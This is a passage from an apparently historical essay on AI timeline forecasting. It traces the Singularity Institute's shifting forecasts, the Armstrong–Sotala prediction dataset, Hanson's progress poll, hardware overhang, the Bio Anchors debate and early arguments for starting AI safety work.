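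Another problem was the choice of curve. The tool mostly used log-normal distributions, like Legg's, but for variables that were years, it counted from 1950. With a median of 2040 and an early edge (one standard deviation) at 2020, this puts the late edge at about 2066. Counting from 2008, when the programmers wrote the tool, would put it at 2093. The tails for dates were therefore not very heavy. The model also stopped at 2070, so it could not distinguish someone who expected AI in 2075 from someone who expected it in 2300.

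### A claim about the century

In January 2011, Salamon and Bostrom gave no year for broadly human-level AI in *The Intelligence Explosion*. They wrote in the abstract that it "may be created" in this century and might soon lead to systems far more capable than all of humanity. The full chapter appeared in 2012 under nearly the same title. Salamon's co-author was now Luke Muehlhauser, who had become the Singularity Institute's executive director.

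Muehlhauser and Salamon began by rejecting the usual forecasting methods. Studies had found that nearly everyone except weather forecasters gives inaccurate probabilities, and that people are too confident. Expert panels had not proved useful for long-range forecasts, and hardly anyone had tested prediction markets on technology. The two also would not assume that Moore's law would continue, or that hardware progress determines software progress.

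They then asked what might change the pace of research. An early draft compared the problem to a man digging a ten-kilometre ditch at 100 metres a day. He should finish in 100 days, but he would finish sooner if twenty more people joined him. AI research might similarly speed up because of faster computers, much larger datasets, advances in neuroscience, machines that do some of the scientific work themselves, and the rewards for being first. It might slow down if Moore's law ended, easy discoveries ran out, society collapsed, or a global totalitarian government took power. Brain emulation made a very late date less likely, since it seemed to need mostly engineering.

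"Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012) concluded that it would be a mistake to be 90% confident that AI would arrive this century, or 90% confident that it would not. It said only that there was a "significant probability" of AI this century.

The claim is easy to defend because any probability between 10% and 90% satisfies it, and no single outcome in 2100 could show that such a probability was wrong. It did contradict people who dismissed the possibility of AI this century, who were the readers the chapter most needed to persuade. It also suited an institute whose researchers disagreed, since Yudkowsky could accept it with a median of 2035 and Shulman with a median in the 2080s.

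### Surveys and a 45-year disagreement

In January 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute held a conference on machine intelligence in Oxford and asked the participants when human-level machines would arrive, assuming that no catastrophe stopped progress. Thirty-five replied. Their median answers were 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for an even chance and 2150 for a 90% chance. Legg answered a similar question that year and gave 2050 as his 90% date. The conference's even-odds year was 2.3 times as far away as its 10% year, but its 90% year was 3.6 times as far away as its even-odds year, much further than a log-normal curve would predict.

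LessWrong's readers were less optimistic. Scott Alexander, who ran the site's surveys, reported that the median guess for the date of the Singularity was 2067 in the 2009 survey and 2080 in the 2011 survey, when the middle half of the answers ran from 2050 to 2150. Neither group was a random sample. The conference attendees had already decided that machine intelligence mattered, and the readers had all read much the same essays.

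Shulman explained his late median in a 2013 LessWrong comment. If no catastrophe stopped progress, he expected loosely human-level AI near the end of the century, though he called the estimate neither stable nor solid. AI had already had sixty years of research and rising computing power, and he thought chips would improve more slowly once their parts were the size of atoms. Big innovations in games, speech, vision and navigation did not seem to be coming faster than before, and the trends suggested decades of further work on many narrow tasks. Genetically enhanced scientists might help, but even on a fast schedule they would do most of their work in the last quarter of the century.

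Yudkowsky, astonished, replied that Shulman was the first "halfway-sane person" he had heard put the median at 2100. He listed what he would have to believe to accept that estimate, including a nearly complete halt to Moore's law by about 2033 and stagnation in academic AI. He had assumed that the Institute's core researchers had long since agreed on a distribution. Shulman later averaged several of his own estimates and got 2083.

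The two men worked together, had read the same evidence, and accepted the same rules for weighing it, yet their forecasts differed by nearly half a century. Their disagreement is better evidence for wide uncertainty than the surveys are, because it can't be explained by one of them being uninformed.

### What makes a prediction trustworthy

Armstrong and Sotala tried to settle the matter with data. They drew on research into expert judgement, which finds that experts do well under certain conditions: the task repeats, they get feedback, and the problem can be divided into parts and analysed objectively. Predicting the date of AI meets almost none of these conditions. Forecasters can still improve their chances of being right by building a model, stating their assumptions, making interim predictions that others can check, and avoiding ambiguity.

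They were especially critical of the argument that AI will arrive once computers match the brain's computing power. They accepted it only if the forecaster had first shown that AI needs just sustained work and no new insights. They cited Bostrom's 1998 paper as an example of the argument, which was a little unfair, since he had discussed at length where the software would come from, though he had admitted that his date was a guess.

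Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year, usually the middle of a range, so that Vinge's "2005 to 2030" would count as 2017. The resulting years often differed by fifty years. More than a third of the predictions placed AI 16 to 25 years after they were made, and fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. The data did not support the popular theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

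Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding was that expert predictions differed little from non-expert ones. Of the predictions they labelled expert, 34% put AI 16 to 25 years away, against 39% of the others. The comparison was mistaken. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, noticed that the public spreadsheet did not record who was an expert. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), she explained that they had apparently misread a column showing whether a prediction relied on expert authority. Kurzweil, Moravec and I. J. Good, among others, were therefore in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong produced new figures by profession.

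| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups clearly differ, although the data are sparse. People trying to build general AI were the most optimistic, perhaps because they know more or because only optimists choose such work. Unfortunately, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) had already repeated the original claim.

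The correction does not make the forecasts reliable. The dates still contradict one another, and according to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, people before and after 2000 placed AI about equally far in the future. People are probably also more likely to publish a prediction if it gives an early date, since AI Impacts found that surveys give medians roughly a decade later than voluntary public statements do.

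The 2014 paper also shows why good forecasters are hard to pick out. The scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which founded AI as a field, had the strongest credentials and the most careful reasoning of their time, but they were badly wrong. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider whom AI researchers disliked, was right about many of the difficulties. By Armstrong and Sotala's criteria, an observer should have trusted the Dartmouth scientists over Dreyfus. In a talk at the Institute's 2012 summit, Armstrong concluded that forecasters should "spread those error bars".

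### Whether a wide distribution hides ignorance

A forecast curve that covers the whole century can look like a finding even when it reflects only ignorance. The Uncertain Future turned users' guesses into a smooth graph, whether or not they knew anything about semiconductors. A very wide curve is also hard to refute, because it is consistent with AI arriving in almost any year.

The tool's makers replied that people know more than they think. Nobody has data on space colonies, but a colony on Mars is clearly more likely than one on Neptune. They argued that people also act on probabilities without stating them. For example, pedestrians watch for cars but not falling anvils, though they have no statistics on anvils. Muehlhauser and Salamon's draft made the same point about retirement savings, which depend on what the saver expects the future to look like.

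A wide forecast is safer, but it gives less probability to the correct year than a narrow forecast that turns out right. One forecaster might spread 90% evenly over 2018 to 2036 and the remaining 10% over the rest of a century, while another spreads everything evenly over the same hundred years. If AI arrives in 2030, the first will have given that year five times as much probability as the second, but if it arrives in 2045, the second will have given that year about eight times as much as the first. Over many forecasts, such comparisons would show who was too vague and who was too sure, but because AI arrives only once, they can't do so here.

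The reply is weaker on where to center the curve, because ignorance may justify a wide curve but doesn't determine its middle. Yudkowsky and Shulman placed their midpoints 45 years apart. The advice in the tool's FAQ to "just widen your distributions" doesn't resolve that difference. The tool's makers had a better answer, which was to compare two people's estimates piece by piece until they found the one that caused the disagreement. Yudkowsky and Shulman began to do this, but neither published a full calculation. The most likely sources of their disagreement were Moore's law and the pace of machine learning.

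### Why the forecasts widened

Failed dates came too late to start the change. The earliest year in Yudkowsky's range was 2005, and he had already stopped hurrying by 2003. Missed dates could have pushed his forecasts back later on. In 2002 the middle of his likeliest range was between nine and ten years away. If he had kept it at that distance, his median in 2013 would have been about 2022. He gave 2035, so he had also come to think the problem was harder.

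Lack of progress does not explain Yudkowsky's change well either. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he saw no particular sign that AI had got stuck. He thought outsiders missed the progress because they were watching for human-like ability, while AI was moving at a "slow but steady pace" along a scale that runs through spiders, lizards and mice. Shulman measured progress on particular tasks and projected it forward, and the slow pace was a major reason for his late date.

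New people and better forecasting habits explain more of what the Institute published. According to Timelines, its leadership changed twice between 2009 and 2011, and the writers who argued for wide distributions (Salamon, Shulman, Muehlhauser and Armstrong) had not been part of the plan to finish by 2010. They often cited the psychology of overconfidence, as did posts on the blogs where the group now met. But giving probabilities was not enough by itself to widen a forecast, since Legg also gave probabilities and his distribution was narrow.

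The best explanation for Yudkowsky's move away from dates is that he no longer had a plan of his own to put a date on. His early dates were for an AI he meant to build himself. Later he was forecasting the work of strangers, which would depend on ideas that neither he nor they had yet.

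## Was the obstacle computing power or missing ideas?

Many of the disagreements over dates were about whether AI researchers lacked computing power or ideas. Forecasters who thought they lacked computing power could extend Moore's law to the year when computers would match the brain, and expect human-level AI soon afterwards. Others saw an "insight bottleneck". They thought computers might already be fast enough and that the date depended on discoveries nobody could schedule.

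Moravec put the most weight on hardware, since he expected the software to follow once machines capable of 10^14 ops were cheap. Bostrom also started from hardware, but he gave a separate date for the software and called it a guess. Clemmensen already thought in 1996 that only software was missing. Yudkowsky's emphasis shifted from hardware to software. He based his 1996 date entirely on computer speeds, but by 2001 he had cut his hardware estimate so far that his own AI design mattered more. Legg wrote in 2009 that computing power was no longer the issue, but he still named a year because he expected bigger computers and datasets to push researchers to find the algorithms.

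By the end of the period, the view that the obstacle was missing ideas was common. Salamon (2011) wrote that most AI researchers suspected software was the bottleneck. Someone who holds this view can still forecast a date if ideas arrive at a steady rate, and Yudkowsky and Hanson argued for years about whether they do.

### Yudkowsky's case for missing insights

In May 2008 Hanson wrote approvingly about Roger Schank, an AI pioneer who used to tell reporters that machines would be as smart as people within his lifetime. Schank no longer believed this and expected only specialized programs, such as one that knew about every shipping accident in history. Hanson, who had worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993, thought Schank's view was standard among experienced researchers.

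In *An AI New Timer*, Yudkowsky (2008) answered that Schank could not know how long it would take to find solutions nobody had found yet. He was equally critical of optimists who blamed AI's past failures on slow computers. He called "Computing power!" a "mysterious answer to a mysterious question", because a researcher who accepts it still has no idea what program to write.

Yudkowsky's examples of real progress were probability theory and Judea Pearl's diagrams of cause and effect. A program that learns the lawn is wet should suspect rain, but suspect it less after learning that the sprinkler was on. Programmers had tried to handle such cases with special rules, but they kept needing more of them. Pearl's method handles all of these cases. Yudkowsky thought AI needed several more discoveries of this kind, and he quoted John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, who said it would take "1.7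 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects".

Breakthroughs like these can come without warning, so Yudkowsky was already advising wide date ranges in this post.

He also thought human evolution contradicted the claim that human-level intelligence needs exponentially more computing power. The human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and people build space shuttles although evolution never selected anyone to do so. He inferred that intelligence has a few deep principles. But the comparison with chimpanzees supports the hardware side nearly as well, because a working design might gain new abilities just from being made a few times larger.

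That December, in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, Yudkowsky attacked several plans for building AI without understanding intelligence. One was to count the brain's operations, buy a supercomputer to match and run the best available neural networks on it. He conceded that copying a brain neuron by neuron, or evolving a mind, would eventually work, but not that neural networks would. When a stranger asked whether he used them, he replied, "I think emphatically not."

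This is the strongest evidence against his version of the insight view, because AI developers later succeeded with something very like the plan he dismissed. Their success does not affect his other objection, that people who don't know how their AI works can't predict that it will turn out well.

### Hanson's thousands of small insights

Hanson agreed that ideas were scarce, but he thought AI needed a huge number of small ones. Ten years earlier, on the Extropians list, he had argued that if half a dozen big insights accounted for most progress in AI, someone could write them on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Yudkowsky replied that the core of general relativity fits into two sentences but still takes years to understand. Hanson also cited Lenat, who had concluded after Eurisko that researchers had already found most of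 the big ideas and now had to collect knowledge piece by piece. Yudkowsky thought Lenat was wrong and pointed out that Lenat's Cyc project had failed all its major goals.

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued the point at length on Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. One of Hanson's examples was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who understood by 1962 that people could use computer tools to build better ones. In 1968 his team demonstrated hypertext, video conferencing and email, but it lost most of its funding a few years later and never came close to dominating anything. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, since most tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

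Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed because improving his tools did too little to help him improve them further. He expected this effect to be much stronger in an AI that could redesign itself. Hanson suggested that AI researchers might already have all the big ideas and lack only the small ones. Yudkowsky found this very odd because people still seemed confused about basic questions.

A commenter on the May post argued that sudden leaps such as the atomic bomb follow long periods of gradual work, and that physicists knew atoms held energy decades before anyone could release it. By the same reasoning, if AI were close, the people making the best practical progress should have some sense of what was missing. This test would probably have misled anyone who used it in 2008, when few leading researchers expected neural networks to take over the field.

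Yudkowsky thought nobody could calculate a date for advanced AI. In *Hard Takeoff*, he argued that no formula could predict progress even after AI started improving itself, because he expected jumps, bottlenecks and insights. Hanson thought a forecaster needed only the number of small ideas still missing and the rate at which researchers were finding them, and he set out to measure both by asking researchers how far they had come.

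### A poll that put AI centuries away

In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson described returning to an AI conference in August 2012, 21 years after he first presented work in the field. The most impressive demonstration he saw was a program that wrote sentences describing short videos, and judges rated 27% of its sentences true. He guessed that his own area had come 5% to 10% of the way to human-level ability in twenty years, without speeding up. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. Hanson kept asking people with twenty years in a subfield and added their answers to the post until 2017.

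If a field covers 5% of the distance in twenty years, the whole distance takes 400 years at that rate, of which 380 remain. The table applies this calculation to some of the answers that AI Impacts collected from the post in *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014).

| Person and year asked | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Human level at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Reasoning by analogy | 5% | 2392 |
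| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Representing knowledge | 10% | 2192 |
| Wendy Hall, 2013 | Computer-assisted training | Less than 1% | After 3990 |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Natural language | 20% | 2093 |
| Boi Faltings, 2013 | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Before 1993 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Natural language | 10% | 2196 |
| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Explanations people can understand | Less than 0.5% | After 5990 |

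In *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, AI Impacts calculated that the median answer put human-level AI 372 years after 2020, which is Mitchell's date. Hanson himself concluded that it would take "at least a century" and perhaps many centuries.

Hanson's respondents were a convenience sample. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organization, described them as people he "happened to ask about AI progress". In 2016 AI Impacts put a similar question to machine learning researchers, and the median result was 36 years from 2020. Answers from the eight respondents with at least twenty years in their subfield implied 142 years, while answers from those with less than ten implied 24. The more experienced researchers may have been better at judging how much remained, or they may have averaged slow early progress with much faster recent progress. Two-thirds of respondents said that progress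 was accelerating.

Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, noticed that these answers conflicted with direct forecasts. Researchers asked for a date typically said thirty or forty years, but the progress they reported implied centuries. Exponential growth could explain the difference. If a program's ability doubles every two years, then ten years before reaching its goal it has only about 3% of the ability it needs. An expert who reports 3% and assumes constant progress will overestimate the remaining time by centuries.

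Hanson's extrapolation also assumes that every twenty years of research produces the same amount of progress, even though the computing power available to researchers grew about a thousandfold over a typical twenty-year period. If that growth continued for 372 years, computing power would increase by a factor of about 10^56. Someone who thinks computing power hardly matters can ignore this objection, but Hanson couldn't easily do so, because he suggested elsewhere that faster computers lead to better algorithms by letting researchers try more ideas.

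Natural language is the clearest test. Cardie's answer was among the most hopeful that Hanson received, and it implied a date near the end of the century. Within ten years of that answer, large language models could hold a conversation, translate and summarize at a level many people would call human. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson still thought AI was probably at least a century away and that its progress was unlikely to be "lumpy" enough to surprise people.

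### Late ideas and spare computers

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, presented at a philosophy conference in Munich in October 2010, Shulman and Sandberg asked what would happen if the insight view was right. They started from an argument they attributed to Moravec, Vinge and others. Cheap hardware would exceed the brain's computing power within several decades, and someone would probably write the software within two decades after that, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. Critics of this argument usually disputed the claim about software.

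Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarized evidence that faster machines had helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, but that better software often produced bigger jumps. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. He suspected that AI depended on rare inventions that adding people could not speed up, since 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten. The billionfold figure was weaker evidence than it looked because, as Moravec had pointed out, AI researchers ran their programs on cheap workstations for most of those years. Nobody had therefore tried giving a general learning program a large share of the new capacity.

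Shulman and Sandberg's main conclusion was that an intelligence explosion could be faster if the limit is ideas rather than hardware. If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will appear as soon as somebody can barely afford to run it, on a machine like the largest supercomputer of the day. Few computers will be left over for extra copies, so any intelligence explosion can start only about as fast as hardware grows. If ideas are the limit, computers keep improving while researchers search. If a machine could have run a human-level AI in 2020 but nobody finds the program until 2050, and computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months, the same money will buy about a million times as much computing power, enough for a million copies or for one that thinks far faster. Researchers call this surplus a hardware overhang.

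A pessimist about software should therefore expect the Singularity to come late but suddenly. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a Singularity that was both late and smooth, which was almost exactly what Hanson believed. The two men made different assumptions about ideas. An overhang accumulates only if AI stays useless until somebody finds the last missing piece. If progress consists of thousands of small improvements, programs get a little better with each one, businesses put them to work, and no large surplus of unused computers builds up.

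Sandberg thought the sudden case was dangerous because societies would be unprepared and the leading team would be tempted to skimp on safety. He considered slowing Moore's law, though he doubted anyone would want to. He also considered speeding up brain emulation so that it might arrive while hardware was still scarce.

### Running a mind and training one

The early hardware estimates compared the brain's operations per second with a computer's. That comparison shows when a computer could run a finished program as powerful as the brain, but it leaves out the computation needed to produce the program. Modern AI developers produce one by training a neural network, which means showing it a great many examples and adjusting its connections a little after each. Training requires a certain total number of operations, so a slower computer takes longer to finish it.

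GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took far more computation to train than it takes to run. It has 175 billion adjustable connections, and reading or writing one token (a word or part of one) takes about two operations per connection, or 3.5 × 10^11 in total. Running it at ten tokens a second therefore takes 3.5 × 10^12 operations per second, about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. In training, the model processed about 300 billion tokens, each requiring roughly three times as many operations as in running, for a total of about 3 × 10^23. A machine just fast enough to run GPT-3 at ten tokens a second would have needed about 2,800 years to train it.

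Bostrom came closest to facing this problem in 1998, since he wanted a brain-like program to learn as a child does, which takes about twenty years. A computer that only matched the brain would take just as long. To finish in three months, a developer would need a computer eighty times as powerful, which adds six to nine years to Bostrom's hardware dates. Legg's argument about the data available in the 2020s was also about training.

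The old brain estimates can also be used to calculate how much computation a brain performs in twenty years. At 10^14 operations per second the total is 6 × 10^22 operations, and at 10^17 it is 6 × 10^25. The computation used to train GPT-3 lies inside that range, as does the figure for GPT-4 (2023), about 2 × 10^25. On this measure, the estimates pointed to roughly the years when general-purpose AI became useful. The match may be partly luck. Evolution has already shaped the brain a person is born with, which ought to reduce the computation needed for learning, and people learn to talk from far less language than the 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3.

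The hardware needed for training also blurs the distinction between Shulman and Sandberg's two cases. A company that can train GPT-3 in one month owns enough hardware to run about 35,000 copies of it at ten tokens a second. Even if computing power determines when human-level AI arrives, the first such system could arrive with a large surplus of computers to run on, so the gentle start they expected from a hardware-limited Singularity is not assured.

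OpenAI researchers found that the computing power used in the largest training runs rose about tenfold a year for several years after 2012, while Moore's law, taken as a doubling every eighteen months, gives only 1.6 times a year. Most of the growth came from developers buying more chips and running them for longer. The extra computing power allowed one general method, a large neural network trained by backpropagation, to replace separately designed programs for recognizing images, transcribing speech and translating text. Researchers had known backpropagation since the 1980s, so for these tasks the hardware side was right that an existing idea needed faster machines.

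### Yudkowsky's 2021 criticism and the replies

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, extended the brain-based forecasts to include the computation needed for training. Her report, usually called "biological anchors" or "Bio Anchors", estimated how many operations it would take to train a transformative AI with the methods of the time. She used several biological comparisons, from the computation in one human lifetime to the computation of all animals during evolution. She assumed this requirement would fall as algorithms improved, and estimated when a developer could afford to meet it. Her median estimate for transformative AI was about 2050.

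Yudkowsky criticized the whole approach in 2021, in an imaginary dialogue that begins with Moravec's 1988 book. He argued that the date of AI depends on three things, and he thought ignorance of any one of them could ruin the forecast. In his view, forecasters can extrapolate the computing power available, but they can only guess how fast knowledge of intelligence will grow, and they know almost nothing about how much computing power AI needs at each level of knowledge.

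Forecasts that assume the same hardware trend can still differ by decades. As an invented example, suppose that, with today's knowledge, AI would need a million times the computing power anyone can afford. If the power people can afford grows tenfold every five years and new ideas cut the requirement tenfold every ten, the gap closes in twenty years. If ideas cut the requirement tenfold every five years instead, the gap closes in fifteen. At the original rates, a billionfold gap would take thirty years to close. If researchers already have enough computing power and lack only one idea, the wait could be almost nothing.

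He also denied that the brain sets even a minimum for the computing power a mind needs. He repeated his 2001 argument that the brain works in slow, parallel steps, and added that it is about half a million times less energy-efficient than physics allows. He was confident that somebody who understood intelligence could build a mind that uses fewer operations than a brain.

Scott Alexander returned to the argument in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), an article read on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast. He credited Cotra with predicting the AI boom and with correctly backing the scaling hypothesis, the idea that general methods keep improving as developers train them with more computing power. He traced most of her error to her estimate of how fast algorithms improve. She had taken it from the only study available, and it turned out to be far too low, which made her forecast date too late.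 In 2022, Cotra had already moved that date earlier.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, argued that Yudkowsky's point about method still stood. Rough estimates work when every input is off by a small factor. If five inputs are each off by a factor of two in random directions, the answer is typically off by less than a factor of five. Rough estimates fail when one input may be wrong by any amount, and averaging several such estimates doesn't help. The reply's best example was the evolution estimate. Over 90% of it turned out to come from nematodes, tiny worms whose nervous systems have little to do with how humans became intelligent. Alexander thought this did no harm, because the highest and lowest estimates cancelled out and the middle one gave nearly the same date on its own.

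The reply also argued that the nature of progress had changed. Developers had found that a model gives better answers if it first works through a problem at length, so they could improve its performance while it was running as well as during training. According to the reply, GPT-5 took only about two and a half times as much training as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the last. A commenter thought this change had given AI about two years of progress with almost no extra resources but did not undermine Cotra's model.

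Alexander's diagnosis supports much of Yudkowsky's argument, because an input that Cotra could not know made her date wrong. But Cotra was right to expect that developers would reach general AI by training neural networks on ever more computing power, without first working out what intelligence is, which Yudkowsky had got wrong in 2008.

### What the record since 2012 can't separate

The simplest hardware forecast failed, since computers passed Moravec's threshold of 10^14 operations per second by 2005 and human-level AI did not follow within a few years. The forecast does much better if it is read as a claim about the computing power used for training, because systems built with one broad method have kept gaining abilities for more than a decade as developers spent more on it.

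New ideas mattered too. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and forecasters could not have predicted that date from hardware trends. But researchers found the transformer and most later improvements by trial and error, and none of them amounted to the theory of intelligence that Yudkowsky had been looking for. Hanson's picture of many modest improvements fits this history better, although the improvements came far faster than his poll implied.

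Recent estimates give computing power and better algorithms about equal credit for progress in AI. The computing power used in training has grown about fourfold a year, while algorithms have become three to four times as efficient each year. These figures can't show what would have happened if only one of them had grown. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, points out that some algorithms work only at scales that earlier researchers did not have the computing power to try. Without the hardware, people might therefore not have found the ideas. New ideas also increased the use of hardware, because companies bought so many chips only once new methods had made them worth buying. An experimenter could train a 2012 network on today's computers to see what hardware alone achieves, but could not find out whether people limited to 2012 computers would have invented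 the transformer.

No one has tested Yudkowsky's strongest claim, that a well-designed mind could run on a modest computer. The success of large models shows that brute force works, but it doesn't show whether someone who understood intelligence could have built a mind on the computers of 2001.

The dispute now concerns AIs that do AI research. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought, a research organization, considers whether they could find better software so quickly that progress would speed up without any new chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines the main objection, that researchers need computers to test their ideas. Economists describe such a trade-off with a formula in which computing power C and research labour L together produce progress:

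progress = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The weights of ½ are an assumption, and ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, no amount of labour can fully make up for a shortage of computers. At ρ = −0.2, an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers working with today's computers would speed up progress by at most 2^5, or 32 times, close to the figure of about 30 that Forethought gives. If ρ is zero or higher, there is no limit to the speed-up. Estimating ρ from past data has the same difficulty as the older argument, because labour and computing power have nearly always grown together.

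## Why work on AI safety before knowing the date?

Yudkowsky's median date for AI was about 2035 and Carl Shulman's was in the 2080s, but both thought AI safety work should start at once. Ten years earlier, the group had been in a hurry for a different reason.

From 1999 to 2001 the reason was a deadline, because Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to bring disaster around 2010 and wanted a superintelligence built first. From the mid-2000s the argument was that the research needed to build a safe AI might take decades, and since nobody knew when AI would arrive, it made sense to start early.

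Deadline urgency disappears if nanotechnology turns out to be far away. Lead-time urgency only weakens if AI turns out to be far away, because the research could take longer than anyone expects. Someone racing a deadline also wants AI sooner, while someone worried about lead time would welcome a delay.

The Institute changed its stated aim accordingly. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes that aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

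### Bostrom on speed and safety

The impatient argued on moral grounds that people die while they wait. Worley had made this argument in his FAQ. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) began with a much larger version. Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has 10^13 stars and that advanced technology could get 10^42 operations per second out of each. At 10^17 operations per second per mind, the figure from his 1998 paper, that is enough to run 10^38 human minds at once. About 10^38 possible lives are therefore lost for each century of delay in settling the supercluster, or about 10^29 per second. Even if only biological humans count, at ten billion per star, the loss is over ten trillion lives a second.

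Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, even though delay wastes vast resources. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nobody could plausibly hasten or delay our reaching them by more than decades. If the resources stay usable for a billion years, a delay of ten million years wastes only 1% of them. Cutting the risk of never reaching them by one percentage point is therefore worth as much as avoiding that whole delay. By the same arithmetic, bringing AI forward by five years is worthwhile only if it raises the risk of extinction by less than about one in 200 million.

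The argument does not show that haste is always wrong, since Bostrom himself wanted superintelligence before nanotechnology for the sake of safety.

Bostrom's conclusion also depends on counting people who do not exist yet. Some utilitarians care only about people who are alive now or will exist anyway. For them, he wrote, speed matters a great deal, because today's people can enjoy the benefits only if advanced technology arrives before they die. Slightly under 1% of the world's population dies each year, so if superintelligence would end ageing, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about one year on this view, instead of ten million.

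Bostrom also addressed readers who thought none of this would happen in their lifetimes. He argued that technological forecasts have such a poor record that nobody could justify putting the chance below about 1%. Earlier writers had instead used failed forecasts to dismiss early dates.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, disagreed with giving extinction special weight. In a conversation with Yudkowsky that Open Philanthropy (2014) published, he drew a rising curve of human progress and said that anything interrupting it would be really bad. He did not think the difference between an unprecedented global catastrophe and extinction should count for very much, and he thought it was highly speculative to say which risks could cause which. On his view, AI is still worth worrying about, but it should be weighed against pandemics and wars on more equal terms.

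### Foundations that take years

Bostrom explains in his paper why safety should come before speed, but not why anyone should begin work on AI in particular. Yudkowsky addressed that question in a chapter for a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited. Yudkowsky (2006) opens the draft by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that "people conclude too early that they understand it".

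Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, argued for starting safety work early without giving a date for advanced AI. He wrote that people usually do not see a technological revolution coming, so nobody should count on a long warning. He argued that the mathematics needed for Friendly AI would take years to develop, and that engineers could not add safety to a finished AI at the last moment because safety depends on the design of the whole system. He admitted that AI researchers agreed on very little, which made the work harder, but he did not think this justified delay.

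He also had a rule of assuming, when he didn't know how fast AI would progress, whichever speed would be worse for the plan. He usually assumed that an AI could suddenly leap far ahead, partly because that was the cautious assumption. But if slow progress were the greater danger to a plan, he would want the plan to survive an AI that stayed near human level for years.

He thought faster computers made the problem worse. With enough computing power, people might build an AI they did not understand, but they would still need to know how to make it safe. Each year of Moore's law therefore reduced the knowledge needed to build a dangerous AI but did little to make a safe one easier to build.

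Anna Salamon made a similar case in *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, the talk that opened the Singularity Summit in New York in October 2009. She told the audience, "We don't know the year," and left out Moore's law so that her argument would not depend on it. She claimed that an intelligence explosion might be sudden, that an uncontrolled one would kill everyone, and that a controlled one could save everything people value. She compared trying to take control after it had started to trying to control an atomic bomb in the middle of the explosion, and concluded that the time to think about the problem was now.

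This shows that the work has to come before the AI, but not that it had to start in 2009. When it had to start depends on how long the work takes, and neither Yudkowsky nor Salamon gave a number for that.

### Salamon's estimate of the value of thinking

Salamon also gave the Summit's closing talk, on the value of finding out what matters. She said people seldom work out which of their options is best before acting. Suppose a donor can't tell which of two charities would do 10 units of good with a donation and which would do 1. Picking at random does 5.5 units of good on average. Spending a tenth of the money to find out, and giving the rest to the better charity, does 9.

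She then applied this to AI with a rough calculation. She put the risk from AI at 7% and the lives at stake at about 7 billion, or 490 million expected deaths. After further guesses about how much extra work could reduce the risk, her slide showed about 800 lives saved for every $100 of funding or half-day of time. She told the audience not to trust the calculation too much, but said the bargain seemed robust even if a slower takeoff made the benefit ten times smaller.

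A reporter covering the event live for The New Atlantis (2009) found the numbers silly and the conclusion, that people should think "damn hard" about the Singularity, a great anticlimax. The reporter did not say which number was wrong. The weakest is probably the estimate of eight lives saved per dollar. At that rate, about $61 million would save all 490 million expected lives and eliminate the danger, so returns would have to fall steeply long before spending reached that level. Salamon later lowered her estimate, though she still thought it was high, and said she would no longer call any particular calculation robust.

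Foresight Institute, which was friendlier to Salamon's aims, came close to reviving the old impatience to build AI. Its *Yet More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit* noted that Salamon and Yudkowsky had both described how badly people make decisions, and took this as one of the best arguments for building AI as fast as possible, since doing better than people is "a low bar". The same post complained that Salamon had left out the value of the AIs' own lives. But an AI that reasons better than people is an improvement only if it pursues something people would want, and Salamon wanted donors to fund work on that problem.

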